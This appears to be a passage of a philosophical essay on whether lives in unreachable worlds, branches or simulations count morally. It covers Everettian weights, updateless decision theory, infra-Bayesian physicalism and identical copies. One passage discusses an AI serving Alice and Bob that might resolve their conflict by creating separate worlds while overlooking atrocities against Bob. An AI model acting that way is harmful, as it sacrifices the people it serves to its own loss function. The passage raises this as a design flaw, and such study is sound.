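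The difference matters a good deal for isolated lives. Under the factual interpretation, a person who ignores the victim in a sealed torture box may be wrong about how much measure the victim has. Under the caring interpretation, she can set the victim's weight to zero without being wrong about any fact, and only a moral argument can change her mind. But the factual interpretation doesn't explain why a suffering person's pain should matter less if he has only a small amount of measure.

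### Branches of the quantum world

Everettian quantum mechanics is a worked-out case for this debate because the physics supplies the weights. In Hugh Everett's interpretation from the 1950s, when a measurement has two possible results, both happen. The world divides into branches, each with its own copy of the experimenter, and the branches then have practically no influence on one another. Each result has a number called an amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch's weight. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Born rule equates this weight with the probability of the result. But it is not obvious how a result can have a probability of 90 per cent if both it and its alternative are certain to happen.

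Counting branches would give the wrong probabilities. Suppose an experimenter repeats a measurement 100 times, and "up" has a weight of 0.9 each time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and in the great majority "up" occurs about 50 times rather than the 90 that the Born rule predicts. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) points out that almost all the copies of the experimenter would therefore conclude that the Born rule is false. Those copies have a tiny total weight, but the paper holds that nothing in the many-worlds theory privileges weight over counting.

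Everett argued for measuring branches by their quantum weight, or Born weight, instead of counting them. Suppose a measurement produces two branches of equal weight, and the experimenter in the second branch then makes another two-way measurement. Counting branches would reduce the first branch's share from a half to a third because of a measurement made in the other branch, but its Born weight would stay at a half. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) reports Everett's proof that any measure unchanged by further branching must equal the Born weights. The proof does not explain why anyone should care about a branch in proportion to such a measure.

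Hilary Greaves addressed that question in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (2004). An experimenter who knows that every result will occur has nothing to be uncertain about, so Greaves proposed that the weights form a "caring measure". They represent how much a rational agent should care about what happens in each branch. If the results have weights wᵢ and utilities uᵢ, the agent should maximise Σ wᵢuᵢ, which others call expected utility. This resembles Dai's caring interpretation, except that the agent may not choose her own weights.

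### What a branching world adds to care about

The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that branching gives agents something new to have preferences about. In a single world, a person can care only about the one future that will happen. In Everett's universe all the branches are real, so she can care about the whole set, including how equally good and bad fortune are distributed across it. Rationality requires her to act on her preferences, but in Price's view it does not require her to prefer the largest weighted sum.

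He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to grow him a new one, and he accepts the small risks of the operation. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's right leg, and leave the copy to wake up without it in another ward. He is much less happy with this, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight does not help.

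Price argues that the same injury is less troubling when it is only a risk because people discount unlikely victims, confident that those victims will never exist. In Everett's universe, the legless man does exist, and his pain is real. Greaves had suggested that successors with low weight are just as real as others, but that there is less of them. Price cannot see why concern for somebody's welfare should depend on the degree to which he exists.

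If the branches contain many real people, choosing between bets resembles dividing goods among a group. Price gives the example of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, yet many people would think it worse because it is unjust. An Everettian might refuse to let any descendant fall below some minimum in order to give others modest gains. She might also buy lottery tickets, accepting trivial losses in most branches to guarantee that somebody wins the jackpot.

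Greaves replied that an agent's successors are all herself, while the people in problems of justice are not. Price thinks this difference is irrelevant, because decision theory concerns whatever the agent cares about now. A parent choosing what is best for a group of children would have no reason to change the calculation if he learned he would be reincarnated as one of them.

According to *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015), Wilson claims that we may treat each branch as a separate possible world of Lewis's kind, which would justify ignoring the other branches. The paper objects that branches share a past and so are not separate worlds. When someone makes a decision before a measurement, all the resulting branches lie in her future, so by Lewis's definition she has good reason to count them as parts of her own world.

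### The Deutsch–Wallace reply

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality alone requires an Everettian to follow the Born rule. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a rigorous theorem. Two of his axioms matter most against Price. Branching indifference means that an agent does not care about a split that leaves all her successors with the same rewards. Diachronic consistency means that if her successors will all prefer one continuation to another, she prefers it too.

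One step of the proof compares two games. In game C, a result with weight 2/3 brings a reward and a result with weight 1/3 brings nothing. In game D, three results have weight 1/3 each, and two of them bring the reward. Suppose the winner in game C makes a further measurement that splits her branch into two equal parts without affecting her prize. By branching indifference she does not mind the split, and by diachronic consistency neither does the agent who chose the game. Game C now has the same weights and rewards as game D. Once the agent erases the irrelevant measurement records, the two games end in the same physical state, so the agent must be indifferent between them, and only the total weight of the rewarded branches has mattered. Repeating such steps and adding some continuity assumptions leads to the Born rule.

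An agent who dislikes inequality between branches can violate diachronic consistency. Suppose a measurement produces two branches of equal weight, and the agent has a welfare of 8 in each. In the second branch, she can later raise her welfare to 14. Before the measurement, she scores both branches together as their average welfare minus the gap between them. Refusing the improvement scores 8, while accepting it scores 11 − 6 = 5, so she wants her successor in the second branch to refuse. But if that successor cares only about her own branch, she will accept.

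Wallace thinks an agent could live with one such conflict, but in Everett's universe people branch trillions of times a second. If their present and future selves disagreed at every split, they could not carry out any plan. He replies to Price that concern for fairness between branches belongs in the agent's utility function. The successor would then still care about the other branch and would refuse the improvement herself, which removes the conflict.

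This concedes an important point to Price, because a utility function can now depend on what happens to people in a branch that nobody can reach. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the proof, where Wallace assumes that an agent can always give all her successors the same reward. Her successors could not all receive "a welfare of 14 while another successor has 8".

Wallace has a stronger reply to those who want to treat every branch equally. The number of branches depends on how finely one divides the physical state, so there is no definite count for a rule to use. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) argues that this does not prove the Born rule, because other rules also avoid counting, and there may be no derivable rule at all. Price describes one alternative, in which every result that occurs deserves consideration but no number measures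 how much. That rule can forbid mutilating a low-weight twin, but it gives little guidance when every option harms somebody in some branch, as almost every option in Everett's universe does.

Even if Wallace's proof succeeds, it does not justify simplicity weighting across Level IV. The proof concerns an agent whose successors divide among branches, and nobody has successors in a structure with different laws. Everett's theorem doesn't help either, because it concerns a quantity that branching preserves, and no process divides one structure into others. Anyone who gives the 10-bit world eight times the weight of the 13-bit world therefore needs another reason for the ratio. If they have none, Dai seems right to call the ratio a preference.

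## Agents whose utility is defined over computations

Wei Dai's suggestion that people might have preferences directly about mathematical structures was part of a design for an artificial agent. He described the design, later known as updateless decision theory, in his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent's utility function takes a list of complete histories, one for each program the agent cares about, and the programs need not interact. This gives existence-counting utility an exact mathematical form.

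### World programs and their histories

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code. It receives an input X, a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Choosing Y affects every program that calls S with input X, because each then receives Y. It also affects programs that contain a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, so a preference about the universe becomes a preference about how that program runs.

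Call the programs P₁, P₂, and so on, and let E₁, E₂, … be their execution histories, the full records of what happens as they run. The utility function is then U(E₁, E₂, …). The agent cannot be certain how the programs would run if it returned Y, so it needs probabilities, which Dai leaves to a component he calls "mathematical intuition". McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning Y as

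EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a list of histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce that list if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility. The formula has no term for distance or observation, so P₁ could be our universe and P₂ one that shares neither space nor time with it.

Dai's first example involves two histories that have no contact with each other. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and gives each history a weight of one half. If it would pay, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 either way. So Dai's agent pays, even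 after it has seen the coin land heads and knows that it will never collect the $10,000. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent still includes the tails history in its calculation after seeing heads.

### Splitting utility into weights

U can be any function of the whole list. It takes a simpler form if the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others. According to Dai, a probability distribution over the programs and a separate utility function for each are then enough:

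U(E₁, E₂, …) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

Independence is a substantial assumption. Suppose that P₁ and P₂ will each contain either happy people or nobody, depending on a coin toss. In the first arrangement, both worlds have happy people on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only P₁ has them on heads and only P₂ has them on tails. Each world has an even chance of happy people in both arrangements, so the weighted sum has the same expected value. But someone who mainly wants there to be happy people somewhere will prefer the second arrangement, which guarantees them, so her U cannot be written as a weighted sum. The same is true for Price's Everettian, who cares how evenly good fortune is distributed across the branches, and for an agent who counts identical computations only once.

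Own-world utility is the special case that gives all the weight to one program, the agent's own universe. If that program is P₁, then w₁ = 1, every other weight is zero, and U = u₁(E₁). An existence-counter spreads the weight over many programs. A sealed simulation on the owner's computer is part of E₁, so the broad and narrow readings of own-world utility have the same weights and differ only in whether u₁ counts the simulated people.

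Each weight, however, belongs to a particular program, regardless of which world the agent is in. Suppose that two computer owners in separate universes have identical memories and both decide by running S. In P₁ the simulation would produce 1,000 happy lives, but in P₂ a hidden fault would prevent it from producing any. The hospital would save ten people in either universe. Both owners give S the same input, so it returns the same answer to both. If the weights on P₁ and P₂, w₁ and w₂, add up to one, running the simulation scores 1,000w₁ and the rescue scores 10, so S runs the simulation whenever w₁ is above one per cent. If all the weight is on P₁, the owner in P₂ lets ten people in her own world die and creates no happy lives there, because her utility function counts only what happens in P₁. An owner who cared about whichever universe was hers, as Lewis's egocentric agent does, would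 instead treat the weights as her chances of being in each one.

Values that depend on several worlds at once can also create a coordination problem. Suppose that one universe calls S with the input 1, another calls it with the input 2, and U is high only if the two outputs differ. If S chooses the best output for each input separately, it may have no reason to favour either answer and may return the same one twice. Dai later revised the theory to deal with such cases. In the revised version, as McAllister formulates it, the agent first chooses f, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, by maximising

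EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

It then looks up f's output for the input it has received. This lets it choose "return A on 1 and B on 2" as a single plan.

Dai left two large problems open: how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out, and how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. The translation problem matters to the computer's owner. Suppose P₂ is the program for the thousand simulated lives. Its history, E₂, is a mathematical fact, so the people in it are happy whether or not anyone runs P₂. The owner can change only E₁, the history of her own universe, which may or may not include a machine that runs P₂. To assign value to the running of P₂, u₁ has to identify a running program in a record of what every particle does, so she needs an account of when a physical universe is running a program.

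### When a universe runs a program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed such an account, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Ogren's post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it as a formal version of the view that a thing exists if the universe carries out a particular computation, anywhere and in any way.

Kosoy explained the theory to Daniel Filan in episode 14 of his podcast AXRP. In the usual model of an ideal agent, she said, the loss function depends only on the agent's own observations and actions. (A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better.) But people care about things they do not observe, such as the suffering of someone they cannot see. Nobody outside a sealed simulation observes what happens in it, so an agent of the usual kind could not have a preference about the simulation's inhabitants.

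An agent that describes the world only through its own inputs is also led to strange beliefs. In Kosoy's example, somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. To this agent, a theory in which the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels go black is barely more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss that theory at once, because nothing about the camera or the towel is special from the outside.

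Kosoy and Appel therefore begin with programs instead of observations. Γ (gamma) is the set of all ways to assign results to a finite list of programs. With two programs, a and b, that each return 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them, γ, gives the correct results. An agent who had not done the calculations could not rule out the others.

α (alpha) is a subset of Γ. It contains every assignment that is compatible with the complete history of the physical universe. If all the members of α give a program the same result, the universe has run that program, or in the theory's terms the program is instantiated. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of 7 × 9. If the answer is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, then nothing in the history of the universe depends on the answer. Nobody has ever entered the sum into a working calculator, done it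 in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

Suppose that the correct results are 0 for a and 1 for b. The more programs the universe runs, the smaller α becomes.

| Programs the universe runs | Members of α |
|---|---|
| Neither | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| Only a | 00, 01 |
| Only b | 01, 11 |
| Both | 01 |

α can also record partial information. If physical history reveals only that a and b have different results, α contains 01 and 10, and neither program is fully instantiated.

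The agent has to work out α from its beliefs about the world. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about mathematics and physics, for instance that the number on a certain screen is the result of program a. The bridge transform converts each hypothesis into a belief about which programs the universe runs. Kosoy gave Filan an informal test for whether the universe is running a program, in which one compares how the physical universe would look if the program returned 0 and if it returned 1. If the two cases look completely different, the universe is running the program, and if they look the same, there is no sign that it is.

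There are intermediate cases too. Suppose a faulty screen displays the program's result 70 per cent of the time and otherwise stays blank, and the agent has no idea what the result is. The two imagined universes look the same only when the screen is blank, so the agent can assign a probability of at most 30 per cent to the program not running.

The words "at most" reflect how infra-Bayesian agents handle uncertainty. Such an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it judges each plan by the distribution that is worst for that plan. The cautious bettor in the example by Greaves and colleagues treated the urn of unknown proportions the same way.

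The exact definition of the bridge transform involves hypothetically changing the results of computations. In the simplest case, the agent considers a combination of γ, α and a physical history. It replaces γ with another member of α and checks whether its original hypothesis allows the new γ with the same physical history. The combination passes only if every such replacement is allowed. Suppose that a screen always shows a program's result and now shows 0. If α contained both 0 and 1, the program would not be running. This α fails because replacing 0 with 1 would make the result 1 while the screen still showed 0, which the hypothesis forbids. If α contains only 0, the combination passes because there is no other result to test.

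### Loss without location

After the bridge transform, the agent no longer needs the physical history. Its loss function, L(γ, α), depends only on the correct results of the programs and on which programs the universe runs. For each policy, the agent supposes that its own source code carries out that policy and finds the worst expected loss its beliefs allow. It then chooses the policy for which this loss is lowest.

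L is a very pure existence-counting function. It does not take location as an input, so a happy life counts equally whether the universe runs it in a brain, on the owner's computer, or in a region that no signal from here will ever reach. Kosoy accepts that, on this view, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan asked her about a quantum world where a computer simulates classical physics and a classical world where a computer simulates quantum physics. She agreed that the loss function could not really distinguish between them.

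Such an agent can still have specific aims. A selfish agent can want the universe to run the agent's source code with inputs that describe a nice bath and tasty food. To build a paperclip maximiser, the programmer needs a model of physics in which a paperclip can be defined, and the agent then wants the universe to run that model with plenty of paperclips in it. Kosoy and Appel also wrote a loss function for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The function counts a stretch of the grid's history as real if the universe has carried out all the steps that lead up to it.

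But the agent cannot favour its own world as a place. If the same happy life could run either here or in another universe, L assigns the same number to both cases. Own-world utility does not fit this form on either reading. The narrow reading has a second problem, because L does not depend on whether a life is simulated. L also does not depend on how many times the universe runs a program, so the owner's thousand simulated lives count as a thousand only if they differ from one another and from every life the universe already runs.

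Kosoy and Appel avoid the paralysis that infinite totals cause, because Γ is a finite set and every loss is a finite number. The agent may suspect that the universe is so large that it already runs every program. Under that hypothesis all policies have the same loss, so the agent's choice depends on its other hypotheses. It behaves much as if the universe were small enough for its choices to affect which lives exist, even if it thinks this unlikely.

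The theory also differs from Dai's over which runs of its own code an agent treats as under its control. Under updateless decision theory, an agent takes account of every program that calls it, including one in which somebody has given it false memories. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent could never rely on its memory and so could not learn. Her agents take responsibility only for runs that follow an unbroken sequence of earlier runs, and they treat a simulation that starts from false memories as an outside event.

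### The monotonicity principle

In the 2021 version of the theory, the loss L must satisfy the monotonicity principle, meaning that it can never rise when the universe runs more programs. Kosoy described this restriction to Filan as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

Kosoy illustrated it with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. One program consists of the agent making a decision after it sees a red room, and the other of the agent making a decision after it sees a green room. The universe may run neither program, only one of them, or both. The principle requires four inequalities:

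L(neither) ≥ L(red only)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only)

L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent may prefer red to green, or green to red. It may also be indifferent between seeing one room and seeing both. But no option can be worse than running neither program or better than running both. The agent therefore cannot prefer not existing to being in the green room.

The restriction comes from the rewriting test. A set α with only one member always passes, because nothing can replace that member. So even when nothing in the physical world seems to depend on a program's result, the agent has to allow that the universe may be running the program. Kosoy connects this with the fact that any description of the world may leave out detail. One can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and each finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one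 leaves out. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes a large number of suffering people.

Because the agent plans for the worst case, a preference that some program not run has no effect on its actions. Let T be the program for the victim's life in the sealed torture box, and suppose we give the agent a loss of 50 if the universe runs T and 0 if it does not. The loss is 50 with the machine on, and the worst-case loss is still 50 with it off, because the universe might be running T somewhere else. The agent will therefore not pay anything to switch the machine off. Kosoy and Appel proved more generally that, whatever loss function we give the agent, it behaves as if the loss at each α were the highest loss at any subset of that α that still contains γ.

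Kosoy herself concluded that, for an agent of this kind, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating an extra, causally disconnected world can never be bad on balance. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, and further copies of it can never make things worse. The physicist who could win ten dollars by creating a million miserable people would therefore have no reason to refuse if her loss function obeyed the principle. Many of the people who told Tomasik they opposed laboratory universes may have been thinking of the inhabitants' suffering, which the principle rules out as a reason to object.

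The agent can still care how lives go, because L also depends on the programs' results. For instance, if one program represents a whole society, the agent can prefer a happy result to a wretched one, but it cannot prefer no society to a wretched one.

Some of the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel construct go further than the principle requires. They count only the best case that the universe runs instead of adding the cases up, so a selfish agent whose code runs in two places, with losses of 3 and 40, has a loss of 3. Kosoy and Appel mention the danger that an AI serving several people might settle a conflict between Alice and Bob by creating a separate world for each and overlooking the atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. They think such an AI would usually do close to what its users wanted, because if the only choice is between destruction and something worse, something has probably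 gone terribly wrong already. The torture box is a counterexample, since somebody can build one in a world that is otherwise going well.

### Possible responses

A reader asked Kosoy how the theory could model human beings, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. She replied that she did not know, and listed some possibilities, ordered roughly from boring to weird:

1. The theory is wrong.
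2. The theory is incomplete, and some extension would remove the restriction. The obvious extensions looked uglier to her, and she could not tell whether they would break anything important.
3. Human beings are not physicalist agents, so the theory does not describe them, although it might still be useful for AI.
4. Human beings are not physicalist agents, and if they thought for long enough they would rightly become convinced that a simulator or deity exists who is one.
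5. The universe has room for only a limited number of computations. Running a worthless one therefore does harm by taking the place of a good one.
6. People are confused in thinking that hell is worse than death. Perhaps people in hell would have no conscious experience.

The argument from limited room explains why an agent would stop a torture program if it could use the computer for happy lives instead, but not why anyone would switch off a machine that would then sit idle. It also doesn't help with laboratory universes, since each would add plenty of room of its own.

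Kosoy connected the suggestion about hell with the idea that only a person's best-off future copy matters to that person. If there were always a "dead copy", the person's experience could pass to it whenever something worse than death happened. To apply this to the torture box, we would have to believe that the victim feels nothing, which removes the reason for caring about the box. A more modest suggestion in the original work was that nobody can be sure death is the end, so a person who prefers death to agony may be giving some probability to an afterlife. But people without that belief also want to stop the torture of strangers.

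Another reader suggested that natural selection produced a fear of suffering that can outweigh the wish to exist, because our ancestors had such a strong need to avoid certain dangers. This may be true, but evolution also explains why people enjoy food and love their children, and few people give them up after learning how those preferences arose.

A critic of the theory argued that the problem comes from worst-case reasoning, because the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism with some reasonable extra assumptions, even without the physicalist part. A year after the original publication, Kosoy herself wrote that the apparent conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

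### The conservative bridge transform

In a 2025 post, Ogren removes the restriction by changing the bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. Ogren calls the original version "liberal" because it keeps every belief that passes the rewriting test. The new "conservative" version starts with only the beliefs in which α is as large as the hypothesis allows, meaning that the universe runs as few programs as possible. It then adds whatever else the definition of a consistent belief requires.

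If the torture machine is off and nothing in the physical world depends on the result of T, the agent can conclude that the universe is not running T. The agent's loss is 0 with the machine off and 50 with it on, so it will give something up to switch the machine off. It can value happy lives in places it will never see and also be glad that there are no miserable lives in those places.

Kosoy and Appel considered this solution in 2021 and called it "cheap". They worried that it would conflict with the natural principle that learning more about the world should only narrow an agent's beliefs about which programs are running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms the conflict with a small example. A single program returns either 1 or 2, and there is only one possible physical history. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes confidently that the universe is not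 running the program. If the agent instead starts with the narrower hypothesis that the result is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program, which it had ruled out under the broader hypothesis.

The odd result follows from one of the theory's two rules for consistent beliefs. An agent cannot be certain of a program's result unless the universe runs the program, so it cannot know that 7 × 9 is 63 if nothing has ever calculated it. The other rule is that γ must be a member of α. Ogren's post proves that the conservative transform produces only beliefs that obey both rules and can produce every such belief, and that applying it a second time changes nothing.

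The main gap is a theory of learning. Researchers usually look for a regret bound, a limit on how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work had not proved any such bounds, and the 2025 post calls their absence the biggest hole in the theory. Kosoy and Appel had expected that keeping only the largest sets would impair an agent's learning in some way, but nobody has yet shown whether it does. Several proofs in the theory's treatment of quantum mechanics also depend on monotonicity, so somebody will have to check whether they hold without it.

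There is also no set of axioms that only one bridge transform satisfies. This gap matters morally as well as technically. Two agents could start with the same physics and the same intended loss function, yet only one would give up resources to stop the torture machine, because their designers had chosen different transforms.

### What a formula can settle

Standard decision theory already allowed preferences about lives nobody can reach. Dai's U and the loss function L both express such preferences exactly, and an agent with either function can be as consistent as one that cares only about its bank balance.

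This consistency has so far been shown only in simple settings. The definitions in infra-Bayesian physicalism cover finite lists of programs, and nobody has written down the program for a human life. Kosoy and Appel suggest that most of what people value involves people and their relationships, so a realistic loss function might draw on a "theory of people" that is implicit in our brains. Nobody has extracted that theory either, so the computer's owner could know exactly what L(γ, α) means and still not know which programs to enter in it.

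A preference can also be consistent without giving anyone a reason to share it, as with the preference for triangular stones on unvisited planets. Someone who does not care about the colonists on Yudkowsky's ship has made no mathematical error, and no theorem about bridge transforms gives her a reason to care.

Between 2021 and 2025, moral judgment influenced the mathematics more than the reverse. The original theory could not represent the wish that a torture program not run. Kosoy treated this as an objection to the theory, and the mathematics was revised to include such a wish.

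## Whether identical copies add value

Suppose the owner's program of 1,000 happy lives is already running on a sealed machine in another city, with the same starting data and inputs. Every person on that machine has exactly the experiences that her double on the owner's machine would have. Existence-counting utility assigns value to a happy life wherever it occurs, but does not specify whether a second, identical life adds value. If identical lives count only once, as they do for an agent built on infra-Bayesian physicalism, running the program again on the owner's machine adds nothing, and the hospital is the better choice. If every life counts separately, as utilitarians have usually assumed, the simulation is still better by 990 points.

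### A hundred synchronised simulations

Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a test case. A powerful being called Omega tells you that all humans, including you, live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the real universe. The copies never communicate, but they have stayed identical because they started from the same code and data and run on very reliable hardware. The organisation that maintains the servers has almost run out of money, so Omega lets you choose between two plans. All 100 of you will make the same choice. Under plan A, the organisation keeps one copy running until the universe ends and shuts down the other 99. Under plan B, it gambles its remaining money, with a 1 per cent chance of winning enough to keep all 100 copies running and a 99 per cent chance of having to shut them all down.

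Let v(n) be the value of having n copies, with v(0) = 0. Plan A is worth v(1), and plan B is worth 0.01 × v(100).

| Value of n copies | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts in full: v(n) = n | 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| One copy is as good as many: v(n) = 1 | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Each further copy counts for less: v(n) = √n | 1 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 |

The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism that counts every copy in full, so it has no preference between the plans. Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would too. He called the underlying intuition "identical copy immortality", meaning that losing some copies matters little as long as one lives on.

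Some readers of his post attributed the preference to risk aversion. But people are usually risk averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. As one reader pointed out, applying this reasoning to simulations assumes that the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, which is the claim in dispute.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. The server you are running on has a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either plan, so the plans are equally good if you care only about the person on that server. Plan A looks better if you would be content for somebody exactly like you to survive. An outsider has no such personal stake, but many outsiders would probably still choose A, because B will almost certainly end human history, and one copy preserves that history as well as a hundred do. One reader compared this to having 100 copies of an undeciphered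 text from a vanished culture, where saving one copy for certain is plainly better than gambling on all of them. However, destroying the other 99 copies of a text harms nobody, whereas each simulation contains billions of people.

Another reader valued both the existence of at least one instance of our world and the survival of his own. If we extend his second concern to everybody's instance, the value of n copies is v(n) = 1 + n whenever any copy exists. Plan A then scores 2 and plan B scores 0.01 × 101, or 1.01. Somebody with this utility function prefers A even though she thinks the people on each of the 99 lost servers mattered as much as the people on the remaining one. Dai's intuition is therefore weak evidence that extra copies have no value. One reader did not share it and thought B was obviously right, because A dooms 99 copies for certain while B gives everyone a chance to survive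 together.

### Fifty more copies elsewhere

A commenter then changed the case by having Omega add that somebody with more money is running another 50 copies of the same simulation, which will continue whatever happens. Plan A now leaves 51 copies. Plan B has a 99 per cent chance of leaving 50 and a 1 per cent chance of leaving 150. The commenter also described a third option, in which the organisation turns off all its servers, leaving the other 50 copies running, and spends the money on having a good time.

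| Value of n copies | Plan A | Plan B | Turn off all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(n) = n | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| v(n) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(n) = √n | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.07 |
| v(n) = 1 + n | 52 | 52 | 51 |

A person who counts identical copies only once would rate A a hundred times as good as B until Omega mentioned the other servers, and would then rate the two plans equally. Those servers may be so far away that no signal from them could ever reach her. If she thinks there is a probability r that safe copies exist, A's advantage over B is 0.99 × (1 − r). Suppose that A has a drawback worth 0.1 on the same scale. She should then choose A only if r is below about 90 per cent, so she needs a cosmological theory to decide whether to save the simulation in front of her.

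The commenter accepted that indifference between A and B is counterintuitive but correct, reasoning that if we may count copies anywhere in Tegmark's multiverse, some are bound to continue. He would have rejected this reasoning if it had also made him indifferent to the third option, switching everything off for a party, but he still preferred A and B to it. Someone who counts identical copies only once would score all three options the same, so his preference requires giving extra copies some value.

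### Duplication and Unification

If identical brains share a single experience, that would be a reason to count them only once. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains that match down to the last atom. Duplication is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike, and Unification is the thesis that there is only one, with two physical bases. Whether there are one or two persons is a separate question, since one person might have two experiences at the same time.

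Bostrom thinks the choice between Duplication and Unification has moral consequences. If Duplication is true, copying a brain in severe pain would add a second agony, which is a strong reason not to do it, but if Unification is true, the copy would add no pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong, or not wrong at all, because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else.

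Suppose there are 100 sealed torture boxes running in exact step, and a passer-by can switch off 99 of them but cannot reach the last. According to Unification, switching them off would not reduce the amount of suffering, so she should not give up even a penny to do it. One of Dai's readers accepted this conclusion. He regarded synchronised copies as one individual in several places, and held that torturing 50 of them is no worse than torturing one. But any of the 99 victims, if asked, would beg her to flip the switch, and it is hard to see what mistake he would be making.

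Unification also makes a person's consciousness depend on remote events. Bostrom imagines your brain entering, at 10:32 tonight, a state that occurs nowhere else in space and time. Until then it had only repeated other brains' states, so under unification it begins to produce experience of its own at 10:32 and stops at 10:34, though nothing in your head would mark either change.

Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, you would now be at the other end, though at no moment did you move across the table. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there are two matching streams of experience at every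 stage, whether the brains have traded places or only their matter.

Bostrom also argues against Unification from the way we use scientific evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and others, through some fault, measure it as 3.1 kelvin. If the true value is 2.7, experiences of reading 2.7 are vastly more common, so our own reading is evidence of the true value. Under Unification, each precise experience occurs exactly once, so misleading readings are as common as accurate ones and our measurement is no longer evidence. A defender could reply that we should weight each experience by the number of brains that have it, but would then have to explain why that number matters to what we should believe and not to what we should value.

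### What happens in a very large universe

Bostrom also makes a moral argument from infinity. If the universe is infinite, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone here does. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause a pain or a pleasure, because all of them already exist. The online essay *Shock Level 5* extends the worry to every decision, much as the indifference argument did with Lewis's worlds. Bostrom thinks we should keep the belief that we influence what experiences there are, and so reject Unification.

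Even if Duplication is true, infinite totals still lead to the paralysis that Bostrom's causal approach was meant to avoid. Counting each experience only once could avoid infinite totals if there are finitely many possible human experiences, but then our acts may add nothing to the total, because every such experience already occurs somewhere. An existence-counter who wants her acts to improve an infinite world needs both Duplication and a way of comparing worlds other than by their totals.

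If the universe is merely enormous, counting identical copies only once would instead make most births and deaths matter very little. Suppose an ordinary patient's life has a one in a million chance of having no duplicate anywhere. Saving ten of these patients is then worth 10 × 0.000001, or a hundred-thousandth of a point. A defender can point out that this need not change anyone's decisions, because saving 1,000 lives is still worth a hundred times as much as saving ten if the same discount applies to all of them.

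But the discount would not be the same for everyone. A longer or stranger life is less likely to have a duplicate. If an eccentric's life has a one in a thousand chance of being unique, then saving her would be worth as much as saving 1,000 ordinary patients. The doctors could prefer her without knowing of any actual duplicate and without considering how much the patients enjoy their lives.

### Whether a second run adds anything new

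A person can accept Duplication and still think the second experience is worth less than the first. Dai raised this possibility when he asked whether the preference for plan A came from a partial belief in Unification or from the moral view that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one.

The usual argument for this view is that a second run contains no new information. One of Dai's readers compared it to a second copy of a book, which seems less important than a first copy of another, equally good book. He also imagined nine identical Bobs and one Alice, all equally happy, eight of whom have to die. Choosing the victims by lot seems wrong to him, because sparing Alice and one Bob preserves more variety. A respondent to *What value extra copies* made the same point with deduplication, which stores repeated data only once, so that a 100-megabyte file and its exact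 copy need little more room than the file alone.

A second copy of a book is of little use to somebody who has the first, because a book's value lies mainly in what readers get from it. But Bob's life has value to Bob, and the second Bob gains nothing from the first one's happiness. The preference for sparing Alice may not depend on discounting anyone's life, either. If n copies of a person are worth v(n) = 1 + n, keeping Alice and one Bob scores 4 and keeping two Bobs scores 3, although the second Bob's life still adds a full point.

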